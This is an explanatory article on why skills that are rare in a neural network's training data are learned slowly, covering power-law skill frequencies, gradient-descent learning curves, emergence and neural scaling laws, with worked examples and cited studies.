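# Why rare skills in training data are learned slowly, and whether rarely sampled capabilities emerge reliably

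## What is a rare skill, and how uneven is training data?

Neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, learn from examples, and some abilities are needed in more examples than others. Nearly every English sentence requires subject-verb agreement, while almost no text requires knowing the rules of an obscure card game. A network tends to learn the common abilities early and the rare ones late, and much of the error remaining near the end of training comes from the rare ones.

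A model might need one skill for one in five training examples and another for one in ten million. In *The Power of Power Law*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network for 200,000 rounds of 256 examples each, or 51.2 million examples in all. In a run of that length, the first skill would come up about ten million times and the second about five. The model would get ample practice at the first skill, but it might learn the second late, only in part, or never. Whether anyone could predict the outcome is a separate question.

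### How training works

A neural network turns an input into an output using a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. One of the models that Wang and colleagues trained has about 600 million of them. Training adjusts these parameters. For a single example, such as a stretch of text whose next word the model must predict, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the output is. Because the loss depends on the parameters, calculus gives the rate at which it changes as each parameter increases. The list of these rates is the gradient.

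One training step averages the gradients of a small random set of examples, the batch, and moves every parameter slightly against that average:

new θ = θ − η × (average gradient over the batch)

The learning rate η, a small number, sets the length of the move. This rule is gradient descent, and most optimizers used in practice are variations on it. The averaging suggests why rare skills are learned slowly. In a batch of 256, an example that needs a rare skill has a weight of 1/256 in the average, and most batches contain no such example. The one-in-ten-million skill would appear in about one batch out of 39,000.

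The training distribution gives the probability of each kind of example during training. Whoever tests the model afterwards may draw examples from a different distribution, and the choice can change the verdict on the same model. Suppose for simplicity that each example needs one skill, that there are d distinct skills, that skill i comes up with probability p_i, and that L_i is the average loss on the examples that need it. Then there are two natural averages:

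training loss = p_1·L_1 + p_2·L_2 + … + p_d·L_d

uniform test loss = (L_1 + L_2 + … + L_d) / d

The first weights each skill by its frequency in training, and the second weights all skills equally. Wang and colleagues trained on an uneven distribution and tested on the uniform one, so a skill that was rare in training counted as much as any other in the test.

### What counts as a skill

Here, a skill is a piece of knowledge or a computation that a model needs for some training examples. The skill frequency p_i is the probability that a random training example, or one position in it, requires the i-th most common skill. A skill is rare when this probability is small.

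Here, "rare" means rare in the training data. In writing on AI safety, the word can also describe something a finished model seldom does, such as giving a harmful answer that a test of a few hundred questions misses but that appears once the public has asked millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies this second kind of rarity. One kind doesn't imply the other. A model may seldom display a behaviour that rests entirely on common knowledge, and users may ask every day for a skill that the training data hardly contains.

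Researchers have no agreed definition of a skill. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which proposes that training consists of acquiring many discrete units, counts both retrieving a fact and executing an algorithm as skills. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) follows an earlier framework by Arora and Goyal and counts only procedural knowledge, such as arithmetic or logical reasoning. Knowing the capital of Chad is therefore a skill only under the first definition. In experiments, researchers choose where one skill ends and another begins. Wang and colleagues define a skill in an arithmetic task as an operation together with its number, such as "+3", and in a question-answering task as a relation, such as "the teacher of".

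The numbered list of separate skills is also an idealisation because skills overlap in use. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model reads and predicts) across models of increasing size. On most tokens, the loss fell at several sizes rather than just once. If discrete skills exist, predicting most tokens must require more than one of them. Michaud and colleagues consider the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete to be probably their riskiest, and they acknowledge that a smooth process might explain the data more simply.

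Skills also differ in difficulty, which frequency does not measure. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) defines the "demand" for a skill as the share of examples that require it, and its "conditional complexity" as how hard it is to acquire given what the model can already do. In the paper's illustration, even if every example requires a network to compute the eighth power of a number, it may be far easier for the network to learn squaring first and then apply it three times. To isolate the effect of frequency, an experimenter has to prevent the common skills from also being the easy ones. Wang and colleagues did this for their main comparison by deciding at random which skills would be common.

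Skills are also not independent of one another. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, describe the assumption of independence as one of the main limitations of the 2023 model, which two of them had worked on. They trained small networks on two families of artificial tasks, then deleted neurons to keep one family and lose the other. The pruned network could often recover part of its performance on the unwanted family after a little more training, so the two families had relied on some of the same parts of the network. How much they shared varied a good deal with the network's random initialization.

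Nobody can list the skills in ordinary text and count them. Much of the exact knowledge about rare skills therefore comes from artificial tasks, where the experimenter builds the list of skills into the data, so we need separate evidence that it applies to language models.

### The power law

The usual description of how frequency falls with rank is a power law:

p_i = i^(−a) / Z, with Z = 1^(−a) + 2^(−a) + … + d^(−a)

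Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponent a sets how unevenly the skills are distributed. At a = 0 all skills are equally common. At a = 1 the tenth skill on the list is a tenth as common as the first, and at a = 2 it is a hundredth as common. When a is close to 1, the pattern is called Zipf's law, after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, who described it for words in the 1930s. The few skills at the top of the list form the head and the many below them form the tail, with no sharp border between them.

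The letter a stands for the whole exponent throughout, but papers use different symbols. Wang and colleagues write the exponent as α, as do Kunstner and Bach (2025) in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*. Michaud and colleagues (2023) write it as α + 1, so their α of 0.083 means a = 1.083.

One of the tasks in *The Power of Power Law* gives a convenient size for a worked example. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and each rearrangement is one skill. The network receives four of them in a row and must output the result of carrying out all four in turn. With d = 120 the formula gives these frequencies, where a "draw" is the random choice of one skill:

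| Exponent a | Commonest skill: share of draws | Rarest skill: one draw in about | Ranks 21 to 120: joint share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 120 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 4.9% | 225 | 63% |
| 1 | 18.6% | 644 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 41.1% | 3,195 | 11% |

A batch of 256 examples with four skills each makes 1,024 draws. When the exponent a is 0, every skill appears eight or nine times per batch. When a is 1.5, the most common skill appears about 420 times per batch, and the rarest appears in roughly one batch out of three. Even that skill is only mildly rare. On a much longer list with the same exponent, the one-in-ten-million skill would rank about 24,500th.

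The last column shows that individually rare skills can add up to a large share of the draws. At a = 1, each skill from rank 21 downwards takes less than 1%, but together they take a third.

The tail's share depends on the exponent and the length of the list. Kunstner and Bach worked with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. If that vocabulary followed the formula exactly with a = 1, the tokens beyond rank 100 would each account for less than one draw in a thousand, but together for about 53% of all draws. With a = 2, their combined share would be 0.6%. When a is above 1, Z approaches a fixed value as the list grows, and the head keeps its share. When a is 1 or less, Z grows without limit, so lengthening the list keeps moving probability from the head to the tail.

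The column also shows how far the two kinds of loss can diverge. A model that has mastered only the 20 most common skills looks nearly finished at a = 1.5, where it fails on 11% of training draws, but it fails on 83% of a uniform test.

### Is real training data like this?

There is plenty of evidence on how unevenly words are distributed. *Stochastic model for the vocabulary growth in natural languages* (Gerlach and Altmann, 2012) analysed word counts from several million printed books, more than a hundred billion words in five languages. In English, "the" makes up about 7% of the text. Frequency is inversely proportional to rank (an exponent of 1) down to rank 7,873, then falls faster, with an exponent of 1.77. Frequency has to start falling faster at some point, because if the second word had half the frequency of "the", the third a third, and so on, the shares would add up to more than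 100% after about a million distinct words. By the fitted formula, the English word at rank 100,000 occurs once in about 7.7 million words, compared with once in 1.1 million if the exponent stayed at 1.

French and Spanish have almost the same exponents and nearly the same breaking point. The break comes much later in German and Russian, at ranks 19,863 and 62,238. Gerlach and Altmann attribute this partly to inflection, since they counted every inflected form as a separate word. Researchers disagree about why there are two slopes. Gerlach and Altmann's model has a finite core vocabulary and an open-ended periphery. Williams, Bagrow and colleagues (2014) argue in *Text mixing shapes the anatomy of rank-frequency distributions* that the second slope instead results from pooling many different texts, and they report support for this in ten languages. Training sets for language models pool texts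 on an enormous scale, so one would expect the break in them on either account.

Zipf's law is only approximate, however. In *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016) used a strict statistical test to check three exact versions of the law against each of 31,075 English texts. The most successful version was compatible with about 40% of the texts, and the next with 15%. The approximation is good enough for most purposes over the bulk of the vocabulary, but it is weakest for the most common and the rarest words.

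According to *Dynamics of core of language vocabulary* (2017), the 2,300 most common English words account for 75% of usage, and Gerlach and Altmann's formula gives nearly the same figure, 77%. Hundreds of thousands of other words make up the remaining quarter.

The tokens that language models read are also unevenly distributed. The usual method of making tokens, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Berman and Stapleton (2026) found in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* that token frequencies move closer to Zipf's law with more merges. Kunstner and Bach found a reasonable fit to a = 1 in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, both for single tokens and for the tokens that follow a given token.

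None of this establishes that skills follow a power law, because words don't correspond one-to-one with skills. The word "the" takes part in many computations, and a single computation, such as continuing a numbered list, produces many different words. Word counts are also weak evidence of deeper structure. *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (2025) shows that strings from a purely random process have a power-law tail too, and recommends treating such curves as a baseline rather than as a sign of linguistic competence.

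For skills, the power law is a hypothesis. Wang and colleagues write that language data "may" be viewed this way, and Michaud and colleagues (2023) list it among their conjectures. Michaud and colleagues also tried to measure it. They took 10,000 tokens that a very small language model predicted correctly and confidently, and grouped those whose gradients pointed in similar directions, assuming that similar gradients indicate the same internal mechanism. They then ranked the groups by size. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with the 1.08 that their theory predicted from the way loss falls with model size.

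They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and some of their curves did not look like clean power laws. The method also assigns each token to a single skill, which they say is probably unrealistic. The result is compatible with both Zipf's law and a noticeably steeper distribution, which differ greatly over a long list of skills. The frequency of the skill at rank 10,000, relative to the most common skill, differs by a factor of more than four between a = 1.08 and a = 1.24.

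## Why does one rare skill take longer to learn than a common one?

Suppose a random training example needs a particular skill with probability p. When p is small, the model learns the skill slowly because examples of it take a long time to appear, the model may need many of them to learn it, and they have little weight in the average gradient. Each of these delays grows roughly as 1/p, so we can't tell from the overall trend which one is responsible.

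### Waiting for the first example

If each example needs the skill with probability p, independently of the others, the first one arrives after 1/p examples on average. The chance that at least one has appeared among D examples is

1 − (1 − p)^D

If each training example has a small, independent probability p of containing a skill, the chance that the skill appears at least once in D examples is about 1 − exp(−pD). That chance is 63% after 1/p examples and 95% after 3/p. A skill with p = 1 in 10 million would have a 0.6% chance of never appearing in a run of 51.2 million examples.

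Seeing every skill at least once takes longer than seeing any particular one. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after a shopper who wants a full set of the coupons hidden in cereal boxes. With d equally common skills, the average number of draws is

d × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d)

because the last missing skill takes d draws on average, the one before it d/2, and so on. For the 120 rearrangements of five objects this comes to 644 draws. Equal frequencies give the quickest collection, as Doumas and Papanicolaou (2015) note in *The logarithmic Zipf version of the coupon collector's problem*. With a = 1, the general formula for unequal frequencies gives about 2,400 draws for the same 120 skills.

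At 1,024 draws per batch, every skill in that task would typically appear within the first three batches, so waiting for examples explains almost none of the delay. Waiting becomes important when a skill is so rare that most batches contain no example of it.

### Needing a minimum number of examples

One example is seldom enough to show what a skill is. Michaud and colleagues assume that a model learns a skill only if the training set contains at least a threshold number of examples of it, τ. If a fraction p of all examples use the skill, the training set must contain about τ/p examples in total.

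Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) estimated such a threshold in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, using an artificial task called multitask sparse parity. Each input is a string of zeros and ones. One part indicates which skill the example needs, and the other contains 32 bits. Each skill has its own three positions in those 32 bits, and the right answer depends on whether the bits there contain an odd or even number of ones. The network has to find the three positions from examples alone.

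A small network acquired a skill once the training set held about 800 examples of it. For a smaller number of examples, n, the formula from Nam and colleagues predicts that the skill reaches 1 − √(1 − n/800) of its full strength, or 29% for 400 examples. Real networks changed more abruptly than the formula predicts and learned less from a few examples. Nam and colleagues suspect that a network treats a few examples of a rare skill as noise in the data for more common ones.

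The threshold depends on the learner as well as the skill. There are 4,960 ways to choose three positions out of 32, and each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices. A program that checked every choice against the examples would nearly always find the right one after 20 examples, a fortieth of the number the network needed.

Unlike a skill, a fact can be stated completely in one sentence, but models still need to see it many times. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, trained small models on web text mixed with invented biographies. The models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer, and recall rose mostly between about 10 and 100 exposures. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), a 360-million-parameter model's accuracy on invented facts rose steeply up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. The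 number of exposures needed differed between these experiments, and there may be no exact moment at which a model has learned a fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) therefore measures recall as a gradual function of the number of encounters.

The first exposure already contains the whole fact, so missing information can't be why more exposures are needed. In Lu and Zhang's mathematical model, each exposure moves the parameters slightly towards the fact, and recall begins once the accumulated progress passes a threshold. Small steps can therefore produce an apparent minimum number of examples.

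### A small share of the average gradient

The size of those steps can be worked out in a simple case. Let one number s, the skill's coefficient, measure how much of the skill the model has, and let s* be the value at which it performs perfectly. Suppose the loss is ½(s* − s)² on an example that needs the skill, and that no other example depends on s. Averaged over the training distribution, the part of the loss that involves s is

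p × ½(s* − s)²

Its derivative with respect to s is −p(s* − s), so one step of gradient descent gives

new s = s + ηp(s* − s)

Each step removes a fraction ηp of the remaining error. After t steps the error is (1 − ηp)^t times what it was at the start, which for small ηp is very nearly exp(−ηpt). If we treat training as continuous, the same result reads

ds/dt = ηp(s* − s), and therefore s* − s(t) = (s* − s(0)) × exp(−ηpt)

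The time needed to shrink the error to a fraction ε of its initial size is

t = ln(1/ε) / (ηp)

Under the 1/p rule, a skill that is a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as many steps to learn. An example of a rare skill produces as large a gradient on that skill's coefficient as an example of a common skill produces on its own. But training averages the gradient over all examples, and examples of other skills add nothing to the rare skill's coefficient, so its average gradient is proportional to p, the fraction of examples that involve the skill.

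A higher learning rate η would speed up the rare skill, but η applies to every skill at once. For a common skill with p = 0.1, any η above 20 makes 1 − ηp less than −1, so the error grows with each step. At η = 10, the common skill is learned in one step, but the error on a skill with p = 0.0001 would shrink by only 0.1% per step.

A chess experiment supports the idea that a skill's share of the gradient matters separately from the number of examples. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained small models to predict the next move in recorded games. In one version, they counted the loss at only 10% of the positions where the player was in check. In another, they counted it at all of these positions but multiplied it by 0.1. The two versions became equally good at choosing legal escapes from check, although the second had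 learned from ten times as many check positions. Check occurs on about 7% of boards, so neither model was short of examples.

### Why there is a plateau and then a rise

In the simple case, progress is fastest at the very beginning and slows down from there. Networks learning sparse parity behave differently: their performance on a skill hardly moves for a long time and then climbs quickly. Nam and colleagues reproduce this shape by making the coefficient a product of two parameters, s = u × v, as when a signal passes through one layer of a network and then another. Gradient descent now gives

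du/dt = ηp × v × (s* − s) and dv/dt = ηp × u × (s* − s)

Each parameter grows at a speed set by the other. If u and v start out equal, they stay equal, and the product obeys

ds/dt = 2ηp × s × (s* − s)

The solution is the logistic curve, which also describes a population growing towards a limit:

s(t)/s* = 1 / (1 + (s*/s(0) − 1) × exp(−2ηps*t))

Training starts from small random parameters, so s is tiny at first. Its growth rate is proportional to its size, so s stays on a long plateau before rising faster. Growth slows again as the gap s* − s shrinks. This S-shaped rise is a simple mathematical form of emergence.

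Frequency and time appear in the formula only as the product p × t. A skill that is ten times rarer therefore follows the same learning curve, but the plateau and the rise each take ten times as long.

The table compares two equally hard skills, one with p = 0.1 and the other with p = 0.0001, when η = 0.1, s* = 1, s(0) = 0.001 and the batch size is 256. It shows when each skill would reach various points, including the 800th example for comparison with the threshold in sparse parity.

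| Event | Step for p = 0.1 | Step for p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| First example, on average | 1 | 39 |
| 800th example, on average | 31 | 31,250 |
| 5% of full strength | 198 | 198,000 |
| 50% of full strength | 345 | 345,000 |
| 95% of full strength | 493 | 493,000 |

When the common skill reaches 95%, the coefficient of the rare one has risen only from 0.00100 to 0.00101. Stopping training there, or even a hundred times later, would reveal no sign that the model was learning the rare skill. Each skill reaches 95% after about 12,600 of its own examples, so the rare skill is no harder to learn per example. It takes longer because its examples are spread over a thousand times as many steps.

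With these settings, the rare skill's small share of the gradient causes most of the delay. Its first example arrives after 39 steps, and 800 examples have gone by after about 6% of the time it takes to reach 95%. A larger learning rate would make the other two causes matter more.

The rare skill also rises more slowly than the common one, and its rise is fast only compared with its own plateau. It takes 295,000 steps to go from 5% to 95%, compared with 295 for the common skill. The two rises look equally steep on a graph with a logarithmic time axis.

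Nam and colleagues tested the logistic curve on a two-layer network with five skills, whose frequencies followed a power law with a = 1.6. They first trained a network on one skill alone and found that it learned 22 times more slowly than the formula predicts, because it also had to discover which three bits mattered. After they slowed the formula by this single factor, it predicted fairly well when each of the five skills would begin to emerge. The network took longer than predicted to finish learning each skill, because several neurons contributed to it and some of them learned slowly. In a transformer, the type of network behind language models, the time a skill needed to reach 5% of full strength also grew as 1/p. However, the rarest skill in the five-skill test was only about 13 times rarer than the most common, far less than the factor of a thousand in the example above.

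### What breaks the 1/p rule

The rule applies when skills are equally hard, as the sparse parity skills are by design. Learning time is proportional to the slowdown factor, 22 in this case, divided by p. A harder skill would have a larger factor, so a skill that is ten times rarer but ten times easier would take just as long to learn.

A model can learn part of a skill from other examples, although the derivation also assumes that it learns nothing from them. Marosi and Antal trained chess models with no loss on positions where the player was in check, then restored that loss. The models needed less than 1% of the data a new model needs to reach the same level, or 3% to 7.5% counting a short warm-up. To test whether the models would learn any new rule as quickly, the researchers scrambled the correct moves in a fixed way. The scrambled rule was about as hard as the true one for a new model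 to learn, but the partly trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for it as for the true rule, so the rest of the games had taught them something specific to escaping check.

Features can also share dimensions inside the network. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same single-skill equation, which holds when each feature of the data has its own dimension in the model. When the researchers squeezed 1,024 features into fewer dimensions, so that the features overlapped, the model learned common and rare features in parallel instead of in order of frequency. This was a toy model, but language models also have far more features than dimensions.

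How much longer a rare skill takes to learn also depends on the optimizer. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that learning time followed the 1/p rule with plain gradient descent. When they used Adam, a common optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter, a parity skill ten times rarer than another took only about twice as long to learn.

Finally, the network may be too small to hold every skill. Michaud and colleagues reason that if each skill takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters can hold only about N/C skills, and more training will not add the rest. The skills it learns are usually the common ones, but not always. Nam and colleagues estimated that each parity skill needs about four hidden neurons, and they trained a ten-neuron network ten times. In one run, it learned the fourth most common skill fairly well but did not learn the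 third at all. Even in a large enough network, the 1/p rule holds only if the model retains what it learned from one example of the skill until the next example.

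## How do many rare skills slow the last part of training?

One rare skill hardly affects the training loss, because few examples need it, but many rare skills together can make the loss fall more slowly for most of a training run. Suppose there are 500 equally hard skills, their frequencies follow a power law with exponent a = 1.4, and the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. The rarer 250 skills account for only 2.3% of the draws. Yet when the network has learned the more common 250, about 62% of the time needed to learn all 500 remains.

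### Adding up the single-skill curves

In the simplest case, the error on a skill shrinks as exp(−ηpt), so a squared-error loss shrinks as exp(−2ηpt). Let every skill start with a loss of 1. The excess loss E, meaning the training loss above its final level, is then a sum with one term per skill:

E(t) = p_1·exp(−2ηp_1t) + p_2·exp(−2ηp_2t) + … + p_d·exp(−2ηp_dt)

A term keeps nearly its full size while 2ηp_i·t is far below 1, and it has almost vanished once 2ηp_i·t is far above 1. The border between learned and unlearned skills therefore lies near the rank n at which 2ηp_n·t = 1. Putting in p_n = n^(−a)/Z gives

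n(t) = (2ηt/Z)^(1/a)

The number of learned skills grows with training time t as t^(1/a), so at a = 2, learning twice as many skills takes four times as long. Chen and colleagues compare the border between learned and unlearned skills to a wave-front travelling down the list of skills.

Now treat every skill above the border as fully learned and every skill below it as untouched. The excess loss is then the joint frequency of all skills beyond rank n. For a long list and an exponent a above 1, an integral approximates that sum:

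E(t) ≈ (1/Z) × ∫ x^(−a) dx, from n to infinity, = n^(−(a−1)) / ((a−1)Z)

Since n grows as t^(1/a), the result is

E(t) ∝ t^(−(a−1)/a)

When a is 1 or less, the integral has no finite value and the outcome depends on the length of the list.

The sharp border is a simplification, but it changes the result little. With the exponential curves instead, the integral gives the same power of t and a constant at most 12% smaller. The S-shaped logistic curve also gives the same power, because frequency and time enter it only as the product p × t. Training k times as long therefore has the same effect on a skill as making it k times more common. After the longer training, the skill at rank i × k^(1/a) is in the state that the skill at rank i had reached before. Skills in each state are now k times rarer, so each adds 1/k as much to the excess loss, but there are k^(1/a) times as many of them. The excess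 loss therefore changes by a factor of k^(1/a)/k = k^(−(a−1)/a).

Training must last 2^(a/(a−1)) times as long to halve the excess loss. That is 4 times as long at a = 2, about 11 times at a = 1.4 and about 2,000 times at a = 1.1. Each further halving multiplies the time by the same factor. Kunstner and Bach prove a matching rule for gradient descent on a model that predicts each token from the one before it.

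The factor is so large near a = 1 because the tail is heavy there. Halving the excess loss requires learning twice as many skills at a = 2 but about a thousand times as many at a = 1.1. Small errors in measuring a therefore change the estimate greatly. Michaud and colleagues obtained two values for language, 1.08 from theory and 1.24 from grouping tokens. Halving the excess loss would take roughly 8,500 times as many steps with the first value and 36 times as many with the second.

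### What happens when the list runs out

The power law describes only the middle of training, when the border has passed many skills but is still far from the last one. A real list ends at some rank d, but the integral behind the power law also includes skills beyond it. The loss therefore begins to fall faster than the power law well before the border reaches d. Nam and colleagues correct for this by adding a constant to the excess loss, roughly the combined frequency of the skills that an infinite list would have beyond rank d. The sum then follows the power law. The correction can be large. At a = 1.1, about a third of the draws from an infinite list would fall beyond rank 50,000.

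Once the border reaches the end, only the rarest skills still contribute, and the excess loss falls exponentially. Every term in the sum shrinks at least as fast as the term for the rarest skill, whose frequency is p_min, so

E(t) ≤ exp(−2ηp_min·t)

and the excess loss reaches a fraction ε of its starting value after at most

t = ln(1/ε) / (2ηp_min)

steps. Convergence thus takes about 1/p_min steps, multiplied by a logarithm that depends on the accuracy required. The most common skill limits the learning rate η to less than 2/p_1. With η = 1/p_1, what counts is the ratio p_1/p_min, which equals d^a.

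For 500 skills and a = 1.4, this ratio is about 6,000. The sum reaches a thousandth of its starting value after about 6,000 steps and a ten-thousandth about 5,000 steps later. If the loss had kept following the power law, each tenfold reduction would have multiplied the total number of steps by about 3,000. The exponential phase is quick by comparison, but it begins only after the network has learned nearly all the rare skills.

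### The Quantization Model

Michaud and colleagues used similar reasoning to explain neural scaling laws, the power laws by which a model's loss falls as developers add parameters, data or training steps. Their Quantization Model rests on three hypotheses:

1. Prediction breaks up into discrete skills. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which skills it has.
2. Some skills reduce the loss more than others, so well-trained models acquire them in a common order. Scaling up a model takes it further down the same list.
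3. The frequencies with which examples call on the skills follow a power law.

In the basic version, each skill a model learns lowers the loss by the same amount on the examples that need it. A model with the first n skills then has an excess loss proportional to n^(−(a−1)), as in the integral above. How the loss changes with each resource therefore depends on how n changes with that resource.

If the number of skills a network can learn is proportional to its number of parameters N, the excess loss falls as N^(−(a−1)). If training repeats a fixed set of D examples and a network needs at least τ examples of a skill to learn it, the last skill learned is the one for which D × p_n = τ. Then n is proportional to D^(1/a), and the excess loss is proportional to D^(−(a−1)/a). If training draws fresh examples and each skill takes a number of steps proportional to 1/p, the excess loss falls with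 the number of steps at the same exponent, (a−1)/a. At a = 1.4, the exponents are 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for both data and steps.

Marcus Hutter's 2021 model, which Michaud and colleagues consider arguably the closest to their own, treats a single example as enough to learn a skill and gives the same exponent for data. So waiting for a first example, needing a minimum number of examples and having a small share of the gradient all give the same power law, and we can't tell them apart from the loss curve either. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from a general model of learning, in which three distinct mechanisms produce curves of indistinguishable shape.

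It is convenient, but not necessary, to assume that all skills reduce loss equally on the examples that need them. A model that lacks a skill might instead guess tokens by their overall frequency, so missing a rare skill would raise the loss more per example than missing a common one. Michaud and colleagues show that the excess loss then gains a term with an extra factor of log n but still looks much like a power law.

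The model also predicts that if the exponent for parameters is x, the exponent for data should be x/(x+1), whatever the value of a. Michaud and colleagues compared this prediction with published measurements from many studies and found the measurements too messy to support or contradict it.

### Exact exponents and the cost in compute

The Quantization Model assumes that learning time scales as 1/p. Nam and colleagues derived this from the equations of training, using the logistic curve for each skill, and then proved the scaling laws, including their constants and error bounds. Their exponents for parameters, data and steps agree with those of Michaud and colleagues.

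The proofs also show when each law applies. The law for steps, for instance, requires a very large training set and a network with room for many more skills than it has time to learn.

Nam and colleagues also derived an exponent for compute, which they define as the number of parameters times the number of steps. Training a small network for too long wastes steps, because it has already learned everything it has room for. Stopping a large network early wastes parameters on skills it never reaches. The best use of a fixed budget is to end training at about the time the network learns the last skill it can hold. The number of steps should therefore grow as N^a, compute grows as N^(a+1), and the excess loss falls as

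compute^(−(a−1)/(a+1))

The table shows the factor by which each resource must grow to halve the excess loss if nothing else limits the network. In the last column, parameters and steps grow together.

| Exponent a | Parameters | Steps or examples | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1.4 | 5.7 | 11 | 64 |
| 1.1 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2.1 million |

### How sudden learning gives a smooth loss

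A network that learns each skill abruptly can still have a smooth training loss, because it learns many skills at once. In the earlier logistic curve example, a skill that started at 0.1% of full strength took 2.5 times as long to reach 95% as to reach 5%. At a = 1.4, skills whose learning times differ by a factor of 2.5 differ in rank by a factor of 1.9. When the 100th skill reaches 95%, the 192nd is therefore just reaching 5%, and the roughly 90 skills between them are partly learned. The rises are far enough apart to see only at the very top of the list. With these settings, the most common skill reaches 95% shortly before the second reaches 5%, but the second and third overlap.

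This calculation assumes that skills do not interfere with one another. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved a similar result without building that assumption into the problem. They studied a two-layer network trained to reproduce a sum of many components, each weaker than the one before. The network makes almost no progress on a component until a predictable time and then learns it rapidly, while the total loss follows a smooth power law. Every input involves every component here, so the components differ in strength instead of frequency, but a power law in strength has much the same effect as one in frequency.

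Michaud and colleagues looked for the pattern using multitask sparse parity. They created 500 tasks with a = 1.4, each depending on three bits out of 100. About 35% of examples belonged to the most common task and about one in 17,000 to the rarest. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons for 200,000 steps, in batches of 20,000 examples. Even the rarest task came up about once per step, so waiting for examples could explain very little of its delay.

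On each task, the loss plateaued and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the average loss over all tasks declined smoothly. Larger networks solved more tasks, roughly in order of frequency. Michaud and colleagues saw the same pattern in networks trained repeatedly on a fixed set of examples when they enlarged the set from 10,000 to 5 million.

The general pattern matched the theory better than the exponents did. Learning time grew as p^(−0.81), so a task ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long instead of ten. The average loss fell as a power of the number of steps, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29. Michaud and colleagues attribute the difference to the faster learning of rare tasks, but this can explain only part of it, because putting the measured 0.81 into the formula gives 0.35. Much of the rest probably comes from having only 500 tasks,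 which makes the loss fall faster than a power law well before the end. The experiments also used the Adam optimizer, which weakened the dependence on frequency in other parity experiments.

Michaud and colleagues repeated the experiment with other values of a. The exponent for parameters was somewhat below the prediction for flatter distributions and above it for steeper ones. The exponent for data was well above the prediction for flatter distributions. They suspect this was because their stopping rule recorded each network at its lowest average test loss, before it had learned every task it could. When they included tasks that a network learned later, the number of tasks learned grew roughly as D^(1/a), as the theory requires.

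### Rare rules in hierarchical data

Parity tasks are separate by design, whereas language is nested, with words forming phrases and phrases forming sentences. Kang, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) studied the effect of rare skills in such data in *How rare events shape the learning curves of hierarchical data*. They give the full theory in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025).

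An artificial grammar generated the data. A rule replaces a class label with a short string of symbols, and further rules replace each symbol with another short string, for L levels, until only tokens remain. The network has to recover the label from the tokens. If all rules are equally common, the test error stays high until the training set reaches a critical size and then drops. If the rules at one level follow a power law, the error falls more gradually, eventually as a power of the number of examples with exponent (a−1)/a.

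This power law begins at around v × m^(L−1) examples, where v is the number of symbols at each level, m is the number of possible rules for each symbol, and L is the number of levels. In one of the experiments, v and m were both 25 and there were two levels, which gives 625 examples. A third level would raise the number to 15,625. Rare rules determine the last part of the curve, which may begin very late in a deep hierarchy.

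The result changed when Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks to predict the last token instead of the label. Rare rules still required more data than common ones, but their frequencies no longer affected the exponent. The loss fell slowly because the network needed a larger training set to detect relations between more distant tokens and so reconstruct deeper levels of the hierarchy. Since language models predict the next token, this result counts against inferring the frequencies of their skills from the exponent of their loss.

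### A steeper distribution lowers the loss but delays the tail

The exponent (a−1)/a increases with a, from 0.29 at a = 1.4 to 0.5 at a = 2, so the training loss falls faster when the skills are more unevenly distributed. In this model, however, an uneven distribution makes it harder for the network to learn its rare skills.

With 500 skills and the same learning rate, the excess loss falls to 5% of its starting value about 11 times sooner at a = 2 than at a = 1.4. But at that point the network has learned only about the 11 most common skills, compared with about 107 when the loss reaches the same level at a = 1.4. The rarest skill appears in one draw in 411,000 at a = 2, compared with one in 17,400 at a = 1.4, so the network takes about 24 times as long to learn it. The training loss falls faster at a = 2 because rare skills count for less in it, but they don't count for less in the uniform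 test loss.

The same effect appears when model size varies instead of training time. In experiments for *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025), the loss fell faster as models grew when the data distribution was more skewed. With a uniform distribution, the loss stayed almost flat until the model reached a critical size and then dropped sharply, because no item was more frequent than the others for a small model to learn first.

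### Power laws that do not come from rare skills

A long tail of skills can produce a power-law loss, but so can other mechanisms. Chen and colleagues made features overlap in a toy network, and its loss in mid-training fell with an exponent of about 1 for every value of a they tried. If the network had learned the features in order of frequency, the exponent at a = 1.1 would have been 0.09.

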